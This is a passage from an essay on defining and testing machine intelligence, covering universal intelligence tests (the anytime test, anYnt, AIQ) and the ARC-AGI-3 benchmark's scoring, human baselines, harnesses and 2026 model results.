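*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague, 2026) goes further and proposes making speed of adaptation the aim of AI research. The goal would be Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many people understand as AI that can do whatever a person can. A system with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could adapt to exceed people at anything they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. It would be measured by how quickly it acquires new skills.

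Their case against generality starts with the claim that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and that we fail to notice how narrow these tasks are. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computer programs easily beat him, so he is good only by human standards, and people in general are bad at chess. Some animals also navigate by echoes much better than people can.

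They then argue that machines cannot achieve generality either. An agent that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so an agent that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They support this with the no-free-lunch theorems and with AlphaFold, a system that made major progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its makers designed and trained it for that one task. They conclude that we should use different AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry.

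Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected LeCun's view of human intelligence in December 2025. He argued that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. People can't do everything, Hassabis said, but a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The Decoder reported this objection and the researchers' reply that, with realistic limits, people can handle only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

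People have no shortcut for learning an arbitrary rule, but neither does any other learner, so this limit doesn't show that people are specialised. Suppose the correct button in a task depends on thirty lights, each on or off. Almost every possible rule is then a list of about a billion answers with no pattern to discover, and learning it at one answer per second would take 34 years without a break. Chess is better evidence that people are specialised, because the game has plenty of structure that computers exploit and people miss.

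The argument about finite energy has a similar weakness. It applies to an agent that has to prepare for every task in advance, but an agent that adapts can wait and use its energy on the tasks it meets. Goldfeder and colleagues also call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments. This is an objection to using the definition as an engineering goal, but the definition can still be used to rank agents, since ranking only requires that some do better than others.

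Part of the dispute is about words. A system that could learn to exceed people at anything they do would be general in the sense most people mean, even if it became a separate specialist for each job. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* makes much the same point about LeCun, who denies that there is such a thing as AGI but expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the charge that they are only arguing about a word, and reply that words matter when they set the goal of a whole field, since the belief that people are general has led some researchers to try to copy people.

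Speed is also harder to measure than the proposal suggests. Suppose a program learns a game in an hour by playing a million games against itself, and a person reaches the same level in ten hours by playing twenty. The program learned ten times faster by the clock but played 50,000 times as many games. The comparison can also depend on the required level of performance. One agent may reach 70% after 10 trials and never get past 80%, while another takes 100 trials to reach 70% but eventually reaches 95%. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't define which tasks count as useful. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards but leave the choice to others, so a test of speed would still depend on its designer's list of tasks.

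### Credit for prior training

They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they treat prior knowledge very differently. They want a system to start with strong assumptions about the world because these help it learn new tasks quickly. It could acquire them by finding structure in large amounts of unlabelled data. Chollet's formula lowers the score for whatever part of a solution the agent already had. ARC Prize explains that with unlimited prior knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" skill for a system without making it any better at generalising.

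Tests for people can mostly ignore prior knowledge. As Wang explains, people start with similar innate abilities, so someone who solves more problems in an IQ test has probably also learned better. A computer program can do well on such a test without being able to learn, as Sanghi and Dowe's did. A definition of intelligence therefore needs to mention prior knowledge only if it covers machines as well as people.

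A language model trained on much of the internet is the extreme case. Its score under Chollet's formula depends heavily on when we count the test as starting. Suppose the learner with a head start in the table above is such a model, and got its 60 bits from training. If the test starts after training, the model scores 0.3. If the test starts before training, P is zero and the training counts as experience. Training is often wasteful, so suppose the model encountered those 60 bits fifty times before retaining them. E then rises from 0.4 to 30.4, and with the same GD the score falls to about 0.01.

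Both figures can be useful. The first measures how well the trained model copes with something new, and the second measures how well the whole training method turns data into skill. A similar choice arises for people. An adult who learns a board game in ten games already has decades of experience, including with other games, and is better compared with the trained model. A newborn is closer to the untrained model, although even a newborn has inherited a good deal from evolution.

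Whether present systems count as generally intelligent depends on whether one measures performance or learning efficiency. A 2026 commentary in *Nature*, described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argues that by reasonable standards they do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checks it against several families of definitions. Only the definitions based on performance supported the claim, and those based on efficient learning did not. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not apply to the systems of late 2026. The distinction between the two measures holds regardless, because a system can perform well without learning efficiently.

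More evidence about the systems can't settle which quantity should be called intelligence. Wang and Chen reach different conclusions even though both judge definitions by four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Chen considers adaptation and learning efficiency among six candidates, but prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions.

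Whether to take an agent's prior knowledge into account can reasonably depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know how well and how quickly it will do the job. Where its knowledge came from matters to them only as a clue to how it will cope with surprises. Someone asking whether the system or its developers deserve credit for its performance has to consider what it knew beforehand.

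Extensive prior training doesn't rule out adaptation, since training can also teach a system how to learn. To find out whether a particular system adapts, a tester can put it in an unfamiliar environment twice, once with a record of its earlier trials there and once without. If the record makes no difference, the system is relying on prior knowledge. If it does better with the record, it is learning from its experience there, even if its weights never change.

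## Universal tests and their results

A tester using Legg and Hutter's formula would need to run an agent in every computable environment, forever, and weight the results by a quantity that no program can compute. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to turn the formula into a test that someone could give to a person, an ape or a program.

### Making the formula practical

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that a short test needs more than a random sample of environments, a fixed number of rounds, and a computable replacement for Kolmogorov complexity, because several features that are harmless in an infinite sum would spoil it.

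Complexity itself was fairly easy to deal with. They adapt Levin's Kt, the measure behind the C-test. The complexity of an environment becomes the smallest value, over all programs that compute it, of

length of the program in bits + log₂ (longest time it takes to answer any action in the first *n* rounds).

Slow environments count as complex, so the examinee will rarely have to wait for one. The limit of *n* rounds is necessary because some environments, such as one that checks whether the current round number is prime, slow down without end, and their complexity would otherwise be infinite.

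The weights cause more trouble, because a random sample would consist largely of the same few trivial environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits carry about 95% of the weight. (The estimate is rough, because each of these environments weighs at least 1/16. Fifteen of them could have 94% of the weight, but 16 would leave nothing for the rest.) If the tester ruled out repeats, the sample would be little more than a list of environments from the simplest upwards.

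Using only complex environments doesn't work either, because they take a long time to learn and many of them look simple to the agent. Suppose one series of 20 choices between two actions leads to an intricate part of the environment, while every other series leads somewhere very simple. An agent that acts at random will find the intricate part about once in a million attempts. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore start with simple environments and raise the complexity as the agent succeeds.

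In many environments, the agent's actions also have no effect on its rewards. A program that gives the same reward in every round is very short, so it has a high weight, but all agents do equally well in it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require environments to be *reward-sensitive*. Whatever the agent has done so far, there must be two courses of action, each at most *n* steps long, that lead to different total rewards. This excludes the permanent hell in Leike and Hutter's construction but still allows irreversible mistakes, such as going through the wrong door and never getting back, as long as the agent's actions still affect its rewards afterward. Many ordinary games fail this requirement because a player can reach a position where every move loses. A designer can fix this by scoring a loss after 45 moves higher than a loss after 25.

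When all rewards are positive, even an agent that acts at random builds up a score, and a faster random agent builds up a higher one. This can be fixed by letting rewards range from −1 to 1 and using only *balanced* environments, in which random action earns 0 on average in the long run. A negative reward doesn't have to be a punishment. An ape could get nothing for a low reward, one piece of fruit for a middling one and two for a high one.

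Finally, Legg and Hutter's cap on the total reward favours agents that act hastily, since most of the reward usually comes in the first few rounds. Dividing the capped total by the number of rounds doesn't help, because the result shrinks towards 0 as the number of rounds grows. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drop the cap and use the average reward per round.

Averaging creates a new loophole in a timed test, because an agent could act at random until it gets lucky and then stop. To prevent this, the test counts only the first actions an agent takes, in proportion to how much of the time had passed when it last acted. If an agent takes ten actions in a 60-second exercise, the last of them at 6 seconds, only the first action counts.

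### The anytime test

These repairs lead to what Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call an *anytime* test, because the tester can stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which should improve the longer the test runs. It works as follows:

1. Set the level of complexity to 1 and the time per exercise to something very short, such as a microsecond.
2. Pick a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that the agent hasn't met, with a complexity at most 1 below the level and no higher than it. If none is left, raise the level by 1 and look again.
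3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and call its average reward R.
4. Multiply the level by 1 + R/2 and the time by 1.5.
5. Return to step 2, or stop and report the average of R over all the environments used.

One of their sample environments is a version of the ball-and-buttons game with a white ball and a black ball in two of the three cells. Pressing the button under the white ball earns 1, under the black ball −1, and under the empty cell 0. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is on the left in two, in the middle in one and on the right in one. The black ball is never on the left.

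Suppose an agent meets this environment when the level is 8:

| Behaviour | Average reward | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses the button under the white ball | 1 | 12 |
| Always presses the left button | ½ | 10 |
| Presses at random | 0 | 8 |
| Always presses the middle button | −¼ | 7 |

Always pressing the left button ignores the balls but still does better than chance, because the white ball is more often on the left. An agent can learn this from its rewards alone.

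The difficulty level falls in proportion to the loss, which discourages cheating. If every failure sent an agent back to easier exercises, the agent could average almost ½ by alternating between a perfect score and −0.01, without facing a hard exercise. Under the actual rule, an agent that has just risen from level 8 to level 12 has to score −⅔ to get back to 8, so its average for the two exercises is only 1/6.

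The very short starting time is meant to suit agents of any speed, but it puts slow ones at a disadvantage. The first 35 exercises last less than a second each, so a person would score about 0 in all of them, and they count towards the average. After 50 exercises, which take about 21 minutes, a person who averaged 0.6 in the last 15 would score 0.18, while a fast program that averaged 0.6 throughout would score 0.6. Speed matters less the longer the test goes on, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say, but each exercise lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the next 50 would take some 26,000 years. In practice the tester has to start at a speed that suits the agent, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow when something is known about it, or use their second version of the test, which counts rounds instead of time. They suggest giving an unknown agent both versions. If it does badly in the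 timed one and well in the other, it is intelligent but slow.

The final score is a plain average, with no extra credit for reaching a high level. In the version that counts rounds, an agent that earns the full reward up to level 10 and nothing above it succeeds in 6 exercises, and one that does the same up to level 20 succeeds in 8. Their scores are 0.12 and 0.16 after 50 exercises, and 0.012 and 0.016 after 500. The more capable agent still scores higher, but both scores approach 0 as the number of exercises grows.

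Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the average for real agents to settle above 0, because complex environments contain many simple patterns that a capable agent can exploit. The whole test depends on this expectation, which they say still needs to be confirmed for the time-limited measure of complexity.

### The anYnt trial

The anYnt project set out to build a universal test. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave an early prototype to twenty people and a computer program (*Comparing humans and AI agents*, 2011). The prototype wasn't adaptive. It had seven exercises of fixed size, and speed didn't count.

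Each exercise takes place in a space of 3 to 9 cells, joined at random by one-way connections. Two figures called Good and Evil move around it, both repeating the same series of actions. Good leaves a positive reward in each cell it enters and Evil leaves a negative one, and the agent collects the reward in the cell where it lands. The agent sees the whole space but has to work out which figure is which. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that the designers avoided an ordinary grid because it would favour people and other animals with a built-in sense of direction.

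The number of moves ranged from 20 in the smallest space to 80 in the largest, for a total of 350, or about 20 minutes at four seconds each. The human participants were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols (Evil was not shown as a skull, for example), with arrows to show whether a reward was positive or negative.

The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward each action tends to bring in each situation, including some of the reward that follows later. It did the same exercises as the people. The researchers had tuned it for this kind of space by trying 400 combinations of its two settings in 1,000 sessions each.

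| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

Random action would earn 0 on average, so both the people and the program did better than chance. Both did worse when the figures followed a more complex pattern, as the theory predicts. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated a pattern's complexity by the length of its compressed form. But the difference between the people and the program was not statistically significant (p = 0.51).

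A sample of twenty people is small, but large enough to rule out a big human advantage on this test. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 0.05 in the people's favour to 0.09 in the program's.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the test isn't general enough, because its scores don't reflect the real difference between people and Q-learning, which they don't consider very intelligent. In the master's thesis behind the trial, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) says the test measures something related to intelligence, but perhaps not intelligence itself.

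This conclusion rests on an opinion formed before the trial, although an objective test is supposed to replace such opinions. The researchers were surely right to trust their opinion over the test, because people can do countless things that a table of rewards can't, and that is much better evidence than seven short exercises. But this means researchers can check a universal test only against comparisons whose answer they already know, and if they discard every test whose results surprise them, they will never learn anything new from one.

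The result has several plausible explanations. According to *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, the environments were simple enough for the program's table to cover with some success, and Good and Evil never reacted to what the agent did. The exercises were also independent, so people had little chance to apply what they learned in one to the next. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited an algorithm better than a person.

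The participants' comments, which Insa Cabrera collected in a questionnaire, suggest another cause. Most participants didn't understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and acted more or less at random before that. They found the patterns hard to memorise and the colours of the cells distracting. The test therefore partly measured how long people took to work out what it was about. Working that out might count as adaptation, but the distracting colours are a fault of the interface.

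The low scores also reflect how short the exercises were. In a separate experiment, Insa Cabrera let several programs make 10,000 moves in a space of eight cells. Q-learning slowly reached about 0.63. A program that followed a fixed rule scored close to 0.5. It moved to Good's cell whenever that cell was within reach, and otherwise moved at random but avoided Evil. The spaces were different, so the comparison with the main trial is rough, but neither the people nor the program seems to have come anywhere near what was possible.

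Insa Cabrera also placed four programs together in the same space. Their rewards didn't depend on one another, so each could have ignored the rest. The fixed rule did as well as before, but Q-learning did worse, because its table listed every arrangement of the figures as a separate situation. In a space of nine cells, three extra figures raise the number of possible arrangements from 648 to 472,392. An agent that could tell which figures matter wouldn't have this problem, so crowded environments may separate simple learners from better ones more clearly than the prototype did.

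Adding other agents to the environments would also make the test more like the conditions in which human intelligence evolved. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe pointed out that a randomly generated environment will almost never contain other intelligent agents, so a tester has to put them there. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) began to explore such environments with learning programs of different abilities that cooperate and compete.

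### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), samples environments by generating random programs, with a coin toss for each bit. Shorter programs therefore appear more often, in the proportions Solomonoff's weights require, so no one has to calculate an environment's complexity. An agent's estimated intelligence is its average reward over the sampled programs.

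This saves a lot of computation. Finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test required running over two trillion programs. However, the tester learns only the length of one program that computes a sampled environment, not the environment's actual complexity.

Legg and Veness chose BF as the reference machine. BF is a programming language with only eight instructions, each a single symbol. The instructions move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read input, write output, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction that writes a random number. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions, then outputs a reward followed by an observation.

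A three-symbol program can read the latest action, write it as the reward, and write it again as the observation. If the actions are numbered from 0 to 4 and the test converts these numbers to a scale from −100 to 100, the rewards are −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100. An agent only has to discover that the highest-numbered action gives the highest reward. Longer programs can contain loops and use earlier actions, and Legg and Veness found many of them incomprehensible once they reached about 30 symbols.

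Since some programs never finish, Legg and Veness discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a round, and about 90% stay within this limit. They also discard programs that never read or never write. An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, so that random action earns 0 on average over the test. This takes less computation than checking that each environment is balanced.

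They compared six agents:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq records the average reward for each action and usually picks the best one, but ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is a simple form of Q-learning.
- Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of the environment and trying out a sample of possible futures.

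Every agent ran on 10,000 sampled programs except MC-AIXI, which is much slower. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked in the order listed, from Random, which scored 0, to MC-AIXI, which scored highest. Shorter runs lowered every learning agent's score but changed only MC-AIXI's rank, because its complex model takes longer to learn.

Legg and Veness also varied the power of a single agent, MC-AIXI. Its score kept rising as they let it examine more possible futures. Basing its predictions on a longer stretch of history helped only up to a point, perhaps because 50,000 rounds were too few to learn a larger model. The test can therefore distinguish an improvement in planning from one in prediction, at least within one agent whose parts the tester can adjust separately.

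The ranking matches what any expert would have predicted, which is encouraging but not a very demanding check. Several agents are refinements of one another, and Legg and Veness first searched for the settings that gave each learning agent its best score. They acknowledge that no experiment can show that a test of intelligence is correct, only that the theory behaves as expected when approximated.

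Legg and Veness also tested whether their results depend on the reference machine. They changed the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, and gave programs more time to run. The pattern of results stayed the same. BF was also the first language they tried, so they hope the results don't depend on a lucky choice. But the variants are all small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness count them as one piece of evidence. A language with built-in geometry or logic would favour different environments.

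People couldn't take the AIQ test in this form because its billion actions would last about 127 years at four seconds each. The anYnt prototype is short enough for people, but it gives both them and the program very little time to learn.

### What a sample can settle

Practical difficulties like these matter a lot to Chen, who treats testability as one sign of a fruitful definition and complains that most definitions of intelligence are impractical to test. He also warns that a definition is imprecise if it relies on words like "broad", which people can interpret as they like. This objection could also apply to "wide" in "a wide range of environments".

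A universal test can give an unbiased result without trying every environment, provided that the tester draws environments at random from a fixed distribution. Suppose the score in each environment lies between −1 and 1, and the tester draws 1,000 environments independently. The chance that their average score differs by more than 0.1 from the average over all environments, weighted by their probability of being drawn, is then below 2%, even if there are infinitely many environments. Leaving environments out still causes random error, which can go either way and shrinks as the sample grows. To halve it, the tester needs four times as many environments.

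Legg and Veness reduce the error further by sampling more programs of the types whose results vary most, then correcting for the over-sampling. They also compare two agents on the same programs, so that neither benefits from an easier sample. These methods make the estimate more precise without changing the quantity being estimated.

Bias comes from environments that could never have been sampled. If an agent averages 0.5 on the 90% of programs that run quickly enough, its average over all programs could be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.55, and drawing more quick programs won't narrow this range. The uncertainty is actually smaller, because some of the discarded programs never produce any output and so aren't environments. Requiring environments to be balanced and reward-sensitive also changes the population, but does so deliberately.

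Sampling can also miss rare environments. A family with a combined weight of 1 in 100,000 will be missing from about nine out of ten samples of 10,000. This hardly affects the score, because even complete failure in that family would lower it by at most 0.00002. But it may matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the agent can play draughts or run a household, since such tasks probably take long programs to describe and so have little weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe don't expect a random generator to produce draughts, and reply that IQ tests don't contain such tasks either. That reply works only where abilities are correlated, as they are in people.

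An adaptive test also needs more than ordinary sampling theory, because the agent's results determine which environments come next. Insa Cabrera describes two agents that both have a score of 0.47 when the test stops, although one score has been steady for some time and the other is still fluctuating. He suggests reporting the variance along with the score. A more complete solution from psychology is *item response theory*, which estimates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they got right and wrong, so that people who answered different questions can be compared. This requires a reliable estimate of each question's difficulty. The anytime test estimates difficulty only by complexity, which is unreliable because complex environments can be easy.

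Taking more samples doesn't help a tester decide which distribution to draw from. This is the reference machine problem again, and the anYnt trial shows how much it matters. More participants and more exercises of the same kind would have measured the difference between people and Q-learning more precisely, but wouldn't have shown that the exercises were the right ones.

One way to avoid choosing a distribution is to score each system in its own surroundings and add up the results. An ant would be scored in and around its nest, and a person at home, at work and in the street. One advantage is that every environment in the test matters to the system. Another is that breadth raises the total, because a system collects more points if it copes with more kinds of surroundings.

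The total depends, however, on how the tester counts surroundings. Counting a house as six rooms rather than one environment would raise its occupant's score without any change in behaviour. Two systems would also be tested in different surroundings, so a higher total could simply reflect easier surroundings. The courier who has memorised a thousand towns would score very well, because all of them are familiar. A system's own surroundings are places to which it, its ancestors or its makers have already adapted, so a tester has to put it somewhere else to find out whether it can still adapt.

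## Tests that use unfamiliar games

A newly invented game can test a system in an environment that neither it nor its makers have encountered. The inventor controls all the rules, people can learn them in minutes, and a computer can count every move. Several recent tests use collections of new games instead of trying to sample all computable environments.

People and programs can play the same games, so a tester can compare them directly. Games are also active environments that a player has to explore. The tester can leave the goal of a game unstated, which isn't possible with a letter series because the subject has to know that the task is to continue it.

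Tests that use unfamiliar games favour people over other kinds of mind, because game designers deliberately choose rules that people pick up easily. The designers of the anYnt trial, by contrast, tried not to favour people. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition of intelligence focused exclusively on people can't claim to be general, and the same applies to a test. A creature that adapts very well to a world it senses through echoes might fail a puzzle about coloured blocks. However, designing games for people gives a rough answer to the reference machine problem, because the regularities that count are the ones people notice.

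### ARC-AGI-3 and its predecessors

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026. It builds on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Its two predecessors were passive tests. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the subject sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the best competition results as 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. By November 2026, the top scores in ARC Prize's *Results* were 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

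ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They explain how to send an action, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning.

In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another makes it pour or dip paint. The player has to discover this, realise that a pattern in the top left corner is the target, and reproduce it by turning the container the right way before dipping. Later levels of a game combine rules from earlier ones.

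The designers assume only what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They exclude letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They consider two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also aim for levels that random play solves no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allow lucky wins on the easy first level. In the game ls20, random play solves that level once in 355 attempts.

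### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent's score for the level is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A game with five levels might go like this:

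| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 8 | 115% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 50 | 64% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

The agent scores 43% for this game. Another rule caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67%, so that efficiency on easy levels can't make up for failing the hard ones. The final score is the average over all games.

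Squaring the ratio penalises agents that try everything until something works. But only moves in the game count as actions, so the score measures how much experience an agent needs rather than how much computation it uses. Restarting a level counts as one action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains, while thinking doesn't count. An agent that has worked out the rules can therefore write a copy of the game and search through millions of moves there without adding to its action count.

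### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play the games. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and the designers kept a game if at least two people finished it. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this test.

People often fail to finish the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

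The baseline was originally the number of actions the second-best player took. Critics in an early online discussion, started by the user lairv, objected to comparing models with nearly the best human result instead of an average one. ARC Prize later switched to the median player, mainly because a single lucky choice could set a baseline that careful players couldn't match. The median still covers only people who completed the level, so scoring 100% is harder than matching the average participant. For the last level of bp35, the median comes from just two people.

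### Hidden games and outside software

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test models that run on their developers' computers, and keeps another 55 for its competition. It bases its official scores on hidden games because a system can get 100% on the public ones without any ability to adapt. ARC Prize showed this by releasing a program that replays human solutions.

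A *harness* is the software that passes the game to a model and the model's actions back to the game. It can also store notes, run code or suggest strategies. According to the technical report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without special software and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness had been built with other games in mind, and ARC Prize concluded that such software adds skill at particular games without making the model more general. It therefore allowed only a minimal harness for official scores.

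Researchers continued to build their own harnesses. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In it, a model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With two Claude models, the harness scored 98.98% on the public games. The stronger model replayed any game on which the first scored below 80, and the higher score counted, so the replays could only raise the total. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists similar systems with scores of 99% to 100%.

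It's hard to say how much of this ability belongs to the models. They wrote the programs themselves, but people had told them to form and test hypotheses, which is a large part of what the games are meant to measure. This is the problem of deciding what counts as part of the agent, and a fixed rule matters more here than in most tests because the human players had no code or notepad.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

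At launch on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) put people at 100% and frontier AI at 0.26%. The best individual model scored 0.5%. These are some of the results on the semi-private games since then:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Minimal harness | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
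| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The last three figures for the minimal harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the year's results. ARC Prize runs each test only once, and with 55 games a mid-range score can easily be several points too high or too low. The order of the models in that column is therefore uncertain, but the overall rise is far too large to be due to chance.

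Efficiency also rose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, using its own memory features at its highest setting, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. The model's best run, however, cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while people received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

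Many models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This fits the view that success in passive environments doesn't guarantee success in active ones, although part of the gap may come from how the model's memory was handled.

### Why the early scores were so low

In the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had both scored below 1%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the models noticed what their actions did but couldn't use this to work out how the game worked. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth action that it could rotate the container and pour paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching keys, as the arcade game Breakout.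 A model could also win a level while misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, and this belief ruined its attempt at the second level.

OpenAI found another cause. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 grids. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

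Some of the apparent reasoning failures were therefore memory failures. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will find it hard to learn from one level to the next. But the models themselves also improved. With the minimal harness, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply. He still ruled out software made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Chollet's distinction seems sensible, since ordinary memory gives a model no hints about the games, and the human players could use their own memory.

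Perception is harder to separate from reasoning. People see a coloured picture, while models receive the grid as text. The designers argue that the format can't have limited Opus 4.6, because it solved the tr87 variant from the same kind of input when it used the Duke harness. That is good evidence for one game, but the harness let the model run code on earlier grids, so it may have used code for some of the perception.

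*DiG-bench* (2026), a collection of text-only games, rewrites five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of characters, keeping the logic as close as possible to the original. People lost the efficiency advantage they had in the original games, so part of it may have come from the visual format. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial and had to be changed for the text versions. The text format also has its own bias, because strings suit language models better than people.

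### Training on similar games

Someone who had played thousands of similar games would need fewer actions in a new one. Unlike Chollet's formula, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't adjust for this, because it counts only experience within the game.

The designers believe that the earlier ARC tests suffered from such training, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. As evidence, they cite a Gemini 3 model that was given an ARC-AGI-2 task as a grid of numbers. In its reasoning, it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC tasks use, although the instructions didn't mention them.

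ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. They also forbid developers to keep data from the tests, plan regular new versions, and compare scores on public and hidden games to look for signs of a leak. That comparison has become hard to interpret. The technical report describes the hidden games as much harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol did score lower on them, but the current ARC Prize testing policy describes the public games as harder. Perhaps the designers misjudged the difficulty at first, but a leak would also make the hidden games look easier.

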